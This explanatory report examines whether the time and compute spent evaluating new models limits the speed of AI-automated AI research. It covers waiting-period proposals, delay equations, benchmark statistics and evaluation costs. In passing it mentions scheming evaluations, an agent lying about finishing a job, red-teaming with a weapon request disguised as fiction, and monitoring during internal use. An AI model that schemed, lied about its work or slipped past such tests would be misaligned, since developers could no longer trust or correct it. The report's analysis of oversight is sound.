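# Whether the time needed to evaluate new models slows AI-automated AI research

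## How AI models help build their successors, and where testing comes in

In AI-automated AI research, AI systems do most of the research and engineering needed to improve AI systems. The leading developers have already automated part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says that counting lines almost certainly overstates the true gain. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025.

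People or AI systems still have to test each new idea and each new model, which takes time, staff and compute (the processing power of AI chips). This testing may limit how fast AI research can go. In a hypothetical example, a developer needs ten weeks of research to produce a better model, then two weeks of testing before that model may do any research itself. If AI researchers work ten times faster, the research takes one week and the full cycle falls from twelve weeks to three. If they work a thousand times faster, the cycle still lasts a little over two weeks. After that, the developer can make the cycle much shorter only by testing faster or by not waiting for the tests to finish.

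It matters a good deal whether such a minimum exists and how long it is. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a study from the research nonprofit Forethought, examined whether AI progress could accelerate through better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. It concluded that the first AI systems able to automate AI research fully could create dramatically more advanced ones within months. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Participants worried that faster progress would leave people less time to notice dangerous capabilities and step in. If each generation of models had to spend weeks in testing, the next would arrive later and people would have more of that time.

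### One turn of the cycle

Toner and colleagues divide AI research between two roles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve compute. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs and build the simulated environments in which models practice. AI systems now do parts of both jobs, but they are much further along in engineering. Work on a single improvement follows a rough order, though the steps overlap and a developer pursues many ideas at once.

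Work on a new model begins with an idea, such as a change to the training method or a new source of data. Anthropic reports that employees working with highly capable models now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Choosing among them takes research taste, which is skill at picking which experiments to run and judging what their results mean. Anthropic says humans are better at this than models for now.

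Researchers then try the idea at small scale, since a full-sized training run is too expensive to use on an untested idea. Anthropic regularly runs a test that resembles a small version of this step. Staff give each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52 times, while a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as speedups of real training, but real training work also requires researchers to measure the result of each change before making the next.

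Small experiments can also mislead. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined working time, for about $18,000 in compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale.

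An idea that survives goes into a large training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Forethought lists the time this takes, which could be months for each generation, as one of two main obstacles to a software-driven explosion. The other is that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel. During a run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points in its training. The developer can test a checkpoint from the halfway mark, for instance, while training continues, to get an early indication of how the finished model will perform.

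Further training then turns the raw model into a useful assistant or agent. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. AI helps supply the tasks. One employee of a frontier company told the Georgetown workshop that he was generating around a thousand new training environments with internal AI tools, far more than he could have made by himself. Each environment needs some way of scoring success, so training already includes a kind of testing.

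An evaluation is any measurement of what a model or a research change can do or tends to do. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. For example, METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, near the upper end of what METR's existing tasks could measure. Many capability evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way so that people can compare models. In the benchmark SWE-bench, each task gives the model a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and the model has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests.

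Safety evaluations measure whether a model could cause harm or tends to behave in ways its developer does not want. For example, a tester might check whether an agent lies about having finished a job. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes methods including fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and adversarial auditing. Adversarial auditing resembles red-teaming, in which people or AI systems try to make a model behave harmfully or fail. A red-teamer might disguise a request for weapon-making instructions as a scene in a novel.

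A developer can then start using the model for its own work (internal use), often before releasing it to customers or the public. Anthropic's chart of its engineers' output marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. Toner and colleagues report that researchers often start working with new models before release. During internal use, the new model begins to write code, run experiments and grade outputs for the generation after it, even if it has not been released.

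### What each kind of testing holds up

Testing enters this cycle at three points: during research, before internal use, and before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides safeguards in much the same way, with containment of models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for external deployment. Testing at each point delays something different, and a figure for one delay is little help in estimating the others.

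A team that wants to know whether a new training method beats the old one must wait for the experiment and the evaluation of its result before building on the method or dropping it. Extra researchers can test other ideas in the meantime, but they cannot help much when each experiment depends on the outcome of the last. Toner and colleagues, writing about other fields of science, call this pattern serial experimentation. The team has to wait again for each new idea, so even short waits can add up.

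Testing a new model before internal use delays the help it can give with research. Research continues with the previous model in the meantime, but only at that model's level. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies should govern the AI they use in-house, recommends that companies run specific evaluations for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, before using a model internally.

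The wait for evaluations can also come after a model is already in use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model that OpenAI had trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

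Safety checks can also delay training. OpenAI announced a slowdown in August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, according to the company statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer while staff did smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the models behaved. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Like a wait before internal use, a halt in training delays the new model's help with research.

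Testing a model before release delays customers' access to it. This affects research only indirectly, by delaying user feedback and the revenue that pays for chips, and by taking staff and compute from other work. A month of testing may barely slow research if researchers can already use the model, but would slow it noticeably if they had to wait for the tests to finish.

Pre-release work also involves more than testing a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists literature reviews, market analyses and consultation with outside experts as possible inputs to a risk assessment. Developers' rules can also apply at different stages of a model's development and release. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would not deploy a model that reached a "High" capability threshold until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. It also required safeguards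 during development, but only for models that reached the more severe "Critical" threshold, whether or not it planned to deploy them.

### Two views of where the limit lies

On one view, checking becomes the limiting step once ideas and code are easy to produce. The reasoning follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a process gets faster, the remaining parts limit the overall pace. At Anthropic, human code review already became a bottleneck as Claude's output grew. In a discussion of the company's figures, Thomas Kwa of METR and several commenters illustrate the size of the effect. If half of a researcher's time originally went on things other than coding, and extra code cannot substitute for any of them, then even infinitely fast coding can at most double the useful output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the wider analysis, which depends heavily on the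 strict assumption that nothing substitutes for anything else.

Poor tests may matter as much as slow ones. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that agents have made progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but AI research can be much more open-ended. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a related problem in agents that edit their own code, test the variants and keep the ones that perform better. Once such an agent has learned everything a fixed benchmark can test for, its improvement slows or stalls.

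On the opposing view, developers can automate checking, shorten it, or run it alongside other work. Language models already grade other models' outputs at large scale (known as LLM-as-a-judge). At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes. The company looked back at bugs that had caused incidents on its claude.ai site, all of which engineers had missed, and estimated that such a review would have stopped about a third of them. Forethought argues that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting quicker. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company runs evaluations throughout training and deployment, so they need not add a separate stage at the end. The ceiling that the Cambridge researchers describe may not be fixed either, since they offer a method for getting past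 it that may also need less compute.

Experience so far has not settled the question. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can each explain away the other side's evidence. Observers can disagree, for example, about whether an obstacle is fundamental or just a flaw in the software tools that someone will soon fix. The absence of a visible bottleneck is also weak evidence, because testing might begin to limit progress only after the rest of the work has become much faster.

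## How a delay changes the speed of the cycle

How much a test slows AI-automated AI research depends on what the researchers do during the test. If nobody can start on the next model until the test is over, the whole wait adds to the cycle. If research continues using the previous model, the developer loses only the extra help the new one would have given. The worked examples below illustrate both cases with hypothetical numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

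### When everything waits for the test

Suppose a developer takes 90 days to produce a model: 60 days of research, 20 of training and 10 of testing, done one after the other, or "in series". If automation makes the research ten times faster, the research takes 6 days and the full cycle takes 36, which is only 2.5 times faster than before. Even if the research took no time, the cycle would still take 30 days, a speed-up of 3. If training took no time either, the 10 days of testing would limit the speed-up to 9.

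Amdahl's law puts this in general form. If a fraction p of the original time goes on the part that improves, and that part becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, p is 60/90, or two thirds, and s is 10, so the speed-up is 1 / (1/3 + 1/15) = 2.5. The speed-up cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p), however large s becomes. This limit is 3 if only research gets faster and 9 if everything except testing gets faster.

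Shortening the test also speeds up the cycle more once the other steps are quick. Halving it saves five days, which makes the original 90-day cycle only 6% faster but the 36-day cycle 16% faster. A developer therefore has little reason to speed up testing early on but much more reason later. Anthropic suggests that organizations may get better at finding and fixing such bottlenecks, and that this may become their most important skill. In its example from computer security, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and patching them became the slow step.

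The example's 20 days of training may be too short. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the time to train a new leading model at about three months. With 90 days of training, the full cycle lasts 160 days, and making research ten times faster shortens it only to 106 days. Testing takes up less than a tenth of that, so the developer would gain far more from shorter training than from faster testing. A ten-day test becomes the main obstacle only once training is also short.

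### When research goes on with the previous model

Testing can also run in parallel with research that uses the previous model, and most proposals for a waiting period take this form. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). They could still use older models.

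Whether training has to wait for testing depends on the rule's wording. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a scheme in which a developer files a fingerprint of a checkpoint with an auditor and may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The developer may keep training the same weights in the meantime. A stricter version would also block training of the next checkpoint until the test period ended. annawang decided against that version, partly because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. It would also create an "algorithmic overhang", roughly a stock of better methods that developers have found but not yet put into a model.

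The cost of a parallel wait is easy to work out for a single model. Say the wait is 60 days and the new model would make research 20% faster than the old one does. In those 60 days the team gets through work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it loses 10 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the team loses 30. In general the loss is

L × (1 − 1/m)

where L is the length of the wait and m is how many times faster research goes with the new model. For one model, the loss can approach the full wait but never exceed it.

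Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same reasoning in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They argue that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. But the loss recurs with every generation, so a 60-day wait can delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by the 126 days in their title.

The older model may not always be "only slightly behind" the new one. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a September 2026 post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, saying that early access to the Astra model had raised productivity so much that the team brought some plans forward by six months. These were plans for shipping products, and the claim came from a company selling the model, so it is poor evidence about the speed of research. Still, if a new model helps that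 much, m is well above 1.2 and the wait slows research correspondingly more.

### How long one model waits, and how many get through

Latency and throughput are two measures of testing speed that are easy to confuse. Latency is the time between the end of a model's training and its first use in research. Throughput is the number of models that pass through testing in a year. If a developer finishes a model every 30 days and each spends 60 days in testing, two models are in testing at any moment, latency is 60 days, and throughput is about twelve models a year.

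More staff and chips can let a developer evaluate more models in a given time without shortening the wait for any one of them. Trammell (2026) makes the same point about experiments in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Extra compute lets a developer run more experiments at once, but some computations within each experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so shortening a single experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips.

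When AI is used to improve AI, the delay before each model can be used matters more than the number of models produced. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every week, but each must wait two months before use. About 52 models a year come out of testing, but each starts contributing to research only two months after its training ends. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of self-improving AI, uses "generation time" to mean the time one trip around the feedback loop takes, from a model to the improved model it helps build. In this example, the generation time cannot fall below two months, however often new models appear.

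Generation time also differs from doubling time, the time capability takes to double. A loop that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. The paper suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, since these can't be worked out from the speed of improvement alone.

### The delay as an equation

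The parallel case can be written as a short equation. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, define an X-month lag as a rule that developers must do AI research with models that are X months old, or with models no more capable than those. Let A(t) stand for the capability of the newest model at time t. With no delay, the simplest assumption is that capability rises in proportion to its current level:

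dA/dt = k·A(t)

Here dA/dt is the rate at which capability rises, and k is the research speed, meaning how much progress a given level of capability produces per month. The solution is exponential growth at rate k, with a doubling time of about 0.693/k (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). With a delay of L months, the models doing the research are those of L months ago:

dA/dt = k·A(t − L)

To find how fast capability now grows, suppose that it still grows exponentially, at some unknown rate r, so that A(t) = A₀·e^(rt). The left side of the equation becomes r·A₀·e^(rt). The right side becomes k·A₀·e^(r(t − L)), which equals k·e^(−rL)·A₀·e^(rt). Dividing both sides by A₀·e^(rt) leaves

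r = k·e^(−rL)

The unknown r appears on both sides, so it has to be found by trial or by computer. The formula is easier to read in doubling times. If D₀ is the doubling time without the delay and D the doubling time with it, the same equation becomes

D = D₀ × 2^(L/D)

The exponent L/D is the number of doublings by which the models in use trail the newest one. If the models in use are one doubling behind, research runs at half speed, so each doubling takes twice as long.

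If capability would otherwise double every 6 months, a two-month delay raises the doubling time to about 7.3 months, because the models in use are then about 0.27 of a doubling behind the newest ones, and 6 × 2^0.27 is roughly 7.3. If capability would otherwise double every month, the same delay raises the doubling time to 2 months, because the models in use are then exactly one doubling behind.

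The table gives more cases, again as illustrations. The half-month column is close to the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic has committed to trying.

| Doubling time with no delay | With a half-month delay | With a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.3 months | 13.3 months |
| 6 months | 6.3 months | 7.3 months |
| 3 months | 3.3 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2.0 months |
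| 0.5 months | 0.8 months | 1.4 months |

The two-month delay adds roughly a month to every doubling in the table, somewhat more in the slow cases and somewhat less in the fast ones. An extra month makes little difference to a doubling that takes a year, but it makes a one-month doubling take twice as long. A fixed delay therefore slows progress proportionally more as the cycle speeds up, so a delay that developers barely notice today could later slow progress more than any other single factor.

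However, the delay only slows progress and does not set a minimum doubling time. If capability would double every three days with no delay, a two-month delay would lengthen the doubling time to about three weeks. Progress would be roughly seven times slower, but still very fast. The ten-day test in the first example does set a minimum, because faster research cannot shorten that cycle to less than ten days.

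### Where the equation can mislead

Progress may not be exponential. If each gain in capability makes the next one easier, doubling times keep shrinking and the developer moves down the table, so the same delay slows progress more each year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines the extreme case, in which capability would reach infinity by a particular date. The infinity mostly marks the point where the mathematics stops describing the world. The paper shows that a fixed delay rules out growth to infinity by any date, because only a limited number of cycles fit into any period. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each cycle brings a larger proportional gain than the last. If each brings the same proportional gain and the cycles cannot get any shorter, growth settles into an exponential. For example, with a 60-day cycle and a 20% gain each time, capability would double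 about every seven and a half months.

In the opposite case, people do the research at a steady pace and new models add nothing to it. Capability then rises in a straight line, and keeping a new model out of research does not slow progress. Real AI research is currently between these two cases, since humans still choose most of the directions.

The equation also applies the delay to every benefit of better AI, which is too strict. A more efficient training method can speed up experiments as soon as researchers find it, even if the latest model is still being evaluated. Suppose half of the growth in research speed, measured in doublings, comes from such improvements. The formula then becomes r = k·e^(−rL/2), and a two-month delay lengthens a one-month doubling time to about 1.6 months instead of 2.

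Another simplification is to treat capability as rising smoothly, when new models raise it in steps. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 meters apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, too close together for most people to notice. In AI development, the steps can be months apart. Even with no waiting period, a developer that finishes a new model every three months is using one that is, on average, a month and a half old. A two-month wait raises that average to three and a half months. If one of the models is an unusually large advance, waiting to use it slows research far more than the average suggests.

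The delay also depends on when the waiting period starts. annawang lists several possible starting points, including the first checkpoint, the final one, and any checkpoint similar enough to the model the developer eventually uses. If the period starts a month before training ends, a two-month wait delays the finished model by only one month.

Limited testing capacity can force models to queue for tests that could otherwise overlap. With a 60-day test and a new model every 30 days, testers have two models on hand at once. If the developer starts finishing a model every 10 days, they have six, and need about three times the staff and compute. With room for only two, they can finish testing one model every 30 days on average. The developer must then either let the rest queue or skip most of them and test only the newest whenever a place opens. Skipping is probably better, but the model in use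 would then be between 60 and 90 days old, instead of between 60 and 70. This problem arises when testing occupies people or scarce chips throughout the wait, but not when a rule merely requires a number of days to pass.

The examples so far assume that every model passes its test. When a model fails, the developer has to find the cause, repair the model and test it again. Suppose that in the 90-day cycle each test has a one-in-four chance of failure, and each repair takes 15 days. On average, the developer then runs four tests for every three models, and the cycle grows from 90 days to about 98. Even if research, training and repairs became instant, a little over 13 days of testing would remain, so the greatest possible speed-up falls from 9 times to about 7.4 times.

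In the parallel case, a failed test lengthens the delay, L. A two-month test, a month of repairs and a second two-month test keep a model out of research for five months. If every model failed once, the six-month doubling time would become about 8.9 months instead of 7.3, and the one-month doubling time would become about 3.1 months instead of 2.

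## The time and compute that evaluation takes during research

Developers test research ideas far more often than they test finished models. One test might take a few minutes on a single chip or several days on dozens. Researchers usually spend most of that time and compute training the models they want to compare, and much less scoring them.

### From an idea to a result

To test a change, researchers train one model with the existing method (the baseline) and another with only that change, then run both on the same benchmarks. If the changed model scores higher, they repeat enough of the test to rule out luck. Then they try the change on a larger model to see whether it still helps.

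*LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing the mix of sources in a model's training data, reports the compute used at each step in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). The researchers trained about 7,000 tiny models to compare different mixes. The smallest had 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and took 0.2 GPU-hours each, or about 12 minutes on one chip. A model with a billion parameters took 233 GPU-hours, and one with four billion took about 1,700. All the tiny models together used about 6,600 GPU-hours, while ten of the largest models used 17,000. The whole project took about 51,000 GPU-hours, including preliminary work and failed jobs.

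Researchers do the larger runs because small-scale gains do not always carry over to larger models. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, an account of building a small open model, warns of this. Small tests can also miss ideas that work only in large enough models. A researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. This works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2, so a team that tried it only on GPT-2 could have dropped it.

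Some benchmarks give better early evidence than others. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compared 465 language models on 30 benchmarks. A benchmark has a strong signal if it spreads models' scores far apart, and low noise if a model's score stays steady from one checkpoint to the next. On benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise, the better of two small models was more likely to also be better at large scale. Averaging a model's scores over several checkpoints improved the predictions, though it means scoring more checkpoints.

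### How many questions a small gain needs

Suppose a change raises a model's score from 60% to 63%. With a different set of questions, the old model might have come out ahead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for how many questions researchers need to detect a gain like this. In simplified notation, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

In this formula, n is the number of questions, and δ is the smallest gain the researchers want to detect, here 0.03. V is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' scores. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size δ.

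The paper's example sets V at 1/9, which assumes that the two models tend to do badly on the same questions. The formula then gives 969 questions to detect a three-point gain. Because the formula divides by δ squared, detecting a one-point gain takes nine times as many, or about 8,700.

The example also assumes that researchers can see the exact probability that a model will answer correctly, which is possible on some multiple-choice tests. When a model reasons at length before answering, researchers see only whether a particular attempt was correct. Under the paper's assumptions, this extra randomness raises V to 4/9, and detecting a three-point gain takes about 3,900 questions with one attempt at each. With ten attempts at each question, about 1,260 questions are enough, but each model has to produce 12,600 answers instead of 3,900. Researchers who can get new questions therefore use less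 compute by adding them than by repeating old ones.

Researchers often can't use more questions to detect smaller gains, because most benchmarks have a fixed number of questions. With 198 questions and one attempt at each, the smallest gain that researchers could reliably detect is 13.2 percentage points. Ten attempts at each question lower this to about 7.5 points. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to about 6.6 points, because a different set of 198 questions might still have favored the other model.

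Repeating an evaluation can also use a lot of compute. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) tested 20 models on four mathematics competitions of 30 questions each, and every model answered every question 80 times. The 192,000 attempts took 7,445 GPU-hours. The most efficient model used 48 GPU-hours for its 9,600 attempts, and the least efficient used 894.

The formula assumes that researchers compare the two models question by question. If they compared only the average scores, they would need about 1,450 questions in the first example instead of 969. Many published comparisons are not this careful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports margins of error 40% to 60% too small. When *evalci* (2026) re-analyzed a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not statistically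 significant. An automated research system that accepted every such apparent gain would soon be basing further work on results that were due to chance.

Adding test questions does not reduce the variation from training, because two runs of the same method with different random starting values produce slightly different models. If the scores of otherwise identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, detecting a one-point gain takes about 16 training runs of each version, and detecting a two-point gain takes about four. Repeating runs this way is practical for small models but hardly possible for full-sized ones. *The Bicameral Model* (2026), a paper on linking two language models, includes a set of ten repeat runs that took about 17 hours each on a single chip.

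### What one benchmark run costs

Agent benchmarks are expensive because an agent may take dozens of steps on each task, and each step calls the model at least once. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Its 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at one task, cost about $40,000, or less than $2 a run, but each setup was tried only once. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, estimates that trying each setup eight times would have cost about $320,000. By October 2026 the leaderboard's data covered 29,923 runs and 54 models, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), but many combinations were still missing because of the expense.

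The software around a model, called its scaffold, also affects the cost. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent scored 40% for $1,577, while another, with a different model and scaffold, scored 42% for $171.

On some benchmarks, every attempt takes hours of computing. MLE-bench, which OpenAI published in 2024, tests an agent on 75 past data-science competitions, with 24 hours on one chip for each. METR's RE-Bench, also from 2024, has seven research engineering problems, each with a limit of eight hours and between one and six chips. In PaperBench (2025), an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and an AI judge grades the results against 8,316 criteria. ResearchGym (2026) withholds the method from five published papers, and the agent has to beat the papers' baselines.

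The Well (2024) tests model designs rather than agents. It contains 16 scientific datasets, such as simulations of fluids and exploding stars. To test a new design, researchers train it on each dataset at five learning rates (a setting for how strongly each training step changes the model), which takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each.

The table uses the Hugging Face article's cost estimates. The elapsed times follow from the limit on each attempt, and leave out grading.

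| Benchmark, one full pass | Chip time | Approximate cost | One attempt at a time | All attempts at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 1,800 GPU-hours | $5,500 | 75 days | 24 hours |
| RE-Bench | 56–336 GPU-hours | $140–$840 (chips only) | 56 hours | 8 hours |
| PaperBench | 240 GPU-hours | $9,500 | 10 days | 12 hours |
| The Well, one design | 960 GPU-hours | $2,400 | 40 days | 12 hours |
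| ResearchGym, three tries per task | 360 GPU-hours | $540–$1,260 | 15 days | 24 hours |

The dollar figures for MLE-bench and PaperBench come from o1-preview and o1, which are now old models. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

But developers mostly need to test their newest models, which have not become cheaper to test. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reported that in early 2025, a set of seven benchmarks cost $109 to run on GPT-4o and $2,767 on o1, mainly because o1 wrote about eight times as much text. In June 2026, The Decoder reported that running the full index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, twice as much as for Claude Opus 4.8. One benchmark in that index, Humanity's Last Exam, cost the company about $2,200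 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis also reported that Fable 5.1, released in September, cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its prices by 75%. The 2025 and 2026 totals are not directly comparable because they cover different benchmarks.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 prices for running software agents once through each of five benchmarks with three frontier models. Prices ranged from $64, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a benchmark of 54 tasks, to $2,270, for Claude 5 on coding problems that include images. SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench, cost between $715 and $935. These are prices for customers, and a developer running its own model pays only for the chips and power.

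A team may need dozens of these passes while it adjusts an agent. Thirty passes over SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.5, at $760 each, would cost about $23,000. Under the same assumptions as in the 198-question example, a single pass over the 500 tasks also can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about eight points. Ten passes lower that threshold to about five points and cost $7,600 per model.

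### Evaluation compared with training

These sums are small for a frontier developer. According to the Hugging Face article, training a frontier language model costs $50 million to $100 million. A hundred runs of the Artificial Analysis index, at $10,000 each, would cost 1% to 2% of that.

For small models that researchers test often, evaluation may take more compute than training. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023), pointed out that this may happen when researchers evaluate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The developers of *Pythia* (2023), a family of open language models, saved 154 checkpoints of each model so that others could study how models change during training.

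Whether testing all of a model's checkpoints takes more compute than training it depends on the model and the test. The smallest Pythia model took 510 GPU-hours to train, so testing its 154 checkpoints takes more compute than training if each checkpoint takes over 3.3 GPU-hours to test. For the largest model, which took 72,300 GPU-hours to train, the threshold is about 470 GPU-hours per checkpoint. IBM found that running a model of similar size through HELM, a broad set of language tests from Stanford University, could take up to 1,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, testing all 154 checkpoints would take about twice as much compute as training the model.

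No leading AI developer has published what share of its compute it uses for evaluation. The available figures come from smaller projects. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down the compute used for Moshi, a speech model. Training took 90%, validation (routine checks during training) took 2.8%, and evaluation took 7.2%. About a quarter of the evaluation compute went to producing samples for people to judge.

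The share of compute used for evaluation varies among other small projects. Scoring took about 2% of the compute for *The Bicameral Model*. In *LinMix*, training took about 32,000 of the 34,000 GPU-hours for the reported experiments, which leaves at most about 7% for scoring. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) lists 78 GPU-hours for a final round of evaluation and 278 for the last stages of training, though the researchers counted the two differently. These figures are not a reliable guide to a frontier developer, whose models are far larger and whose tests include long agent tasks.

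The share also depends on what counts as testing. Training Moshi's final models took less than 4% of the total compute. Designing the model and tuning its settings took 71%, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Much of the design compute presumably went to training models to find out whether an idea worked. If that counts as testing, testing ideas used far more compute than training the final models, even though scoring was a small part of it.

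Better disclosure might not show how much compute goes to evaluation either. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute. But their categories put evaluations under "internal inference", together with coding agents and the attempts that models make during reinforcement learning, and outsiders would see only the total for all of these.

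### How researchers shrink tests

Researchers can often get nearly the same result from a much smaller test. With fixed sets of questions, they have cut compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in almost the same order. With agent tasks, the largest reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. When the test involves training a model, the Hugging Face article found no general method that saves compute.

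Perlitz and colleagues saved compute by testing in stages. Their method, Flash-HELM, divides the ranking into tiers: 1st place, 2nd to 4th, 5th to 9th, 10th to 19th, and 20th or lower. Higher tiers require a more precise ranking. Flash-HELM first tests a new model on 20 examples from each part of the benchmark. If this ranks the model 30th, give or take six places, it is 24th at best, so it belongs in the bottom tier and testing stops. If the first result is 12th, with the same margin, the model could be as high as 6th, so testing continues with 50 examples, and if necessary with 200, then 1,000, then all of them. The researchers tried this on seven models they had not used to design the method. All seven came out close to their full-benchmark ranks, with up to 200 times less compute.

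Researchers can also choose the most informative questions in advance. tinyBenchmarks (2024) does this for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions. It uses earlier models' results on each question to estimate how hard the question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. This technique, called item response theory, comes from educational testing. The method then groups questions that behave alike and keeps one from each group, giving more weight to those from larger groups. A new model answers only 100 questions, and the estimate of its full score is off by about 2%.

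Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink because they usually have only dozens or hundreds of tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) suggests keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that nearly every agent fails does little to show which agent is better. In item response theory, the information a task provides is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an agent solves it. That product is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 when p is 30% or 70%, and about 0.05 when p is 5%.

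To apply the rule, testers first run five to ten agents on the full benchmark to estimate how hard each task is. They keep the tasks in the middle band and run later agents only on those, with an occasional full run to check that the order still holds. Across seven benchmarks, this reduced 1,006 tasks to 373. It didn't work for an eighth benchmark, SciCode, because only four of its 65 tasks fell in the middle band. A big jump in model capability can make the chosen tasks too easy, and testers then have to run the full benchmark and choose again. If AI-automated AI research produces such jumps more often, the savings will be smaller.

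It is less clear whether choosing tasks carefully beats picking them at random. Ndzomga found that an unlucky random sample could badly distort the ranking. But *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites a study in which random sampling worked well, particularly for systems not in the earlier data.

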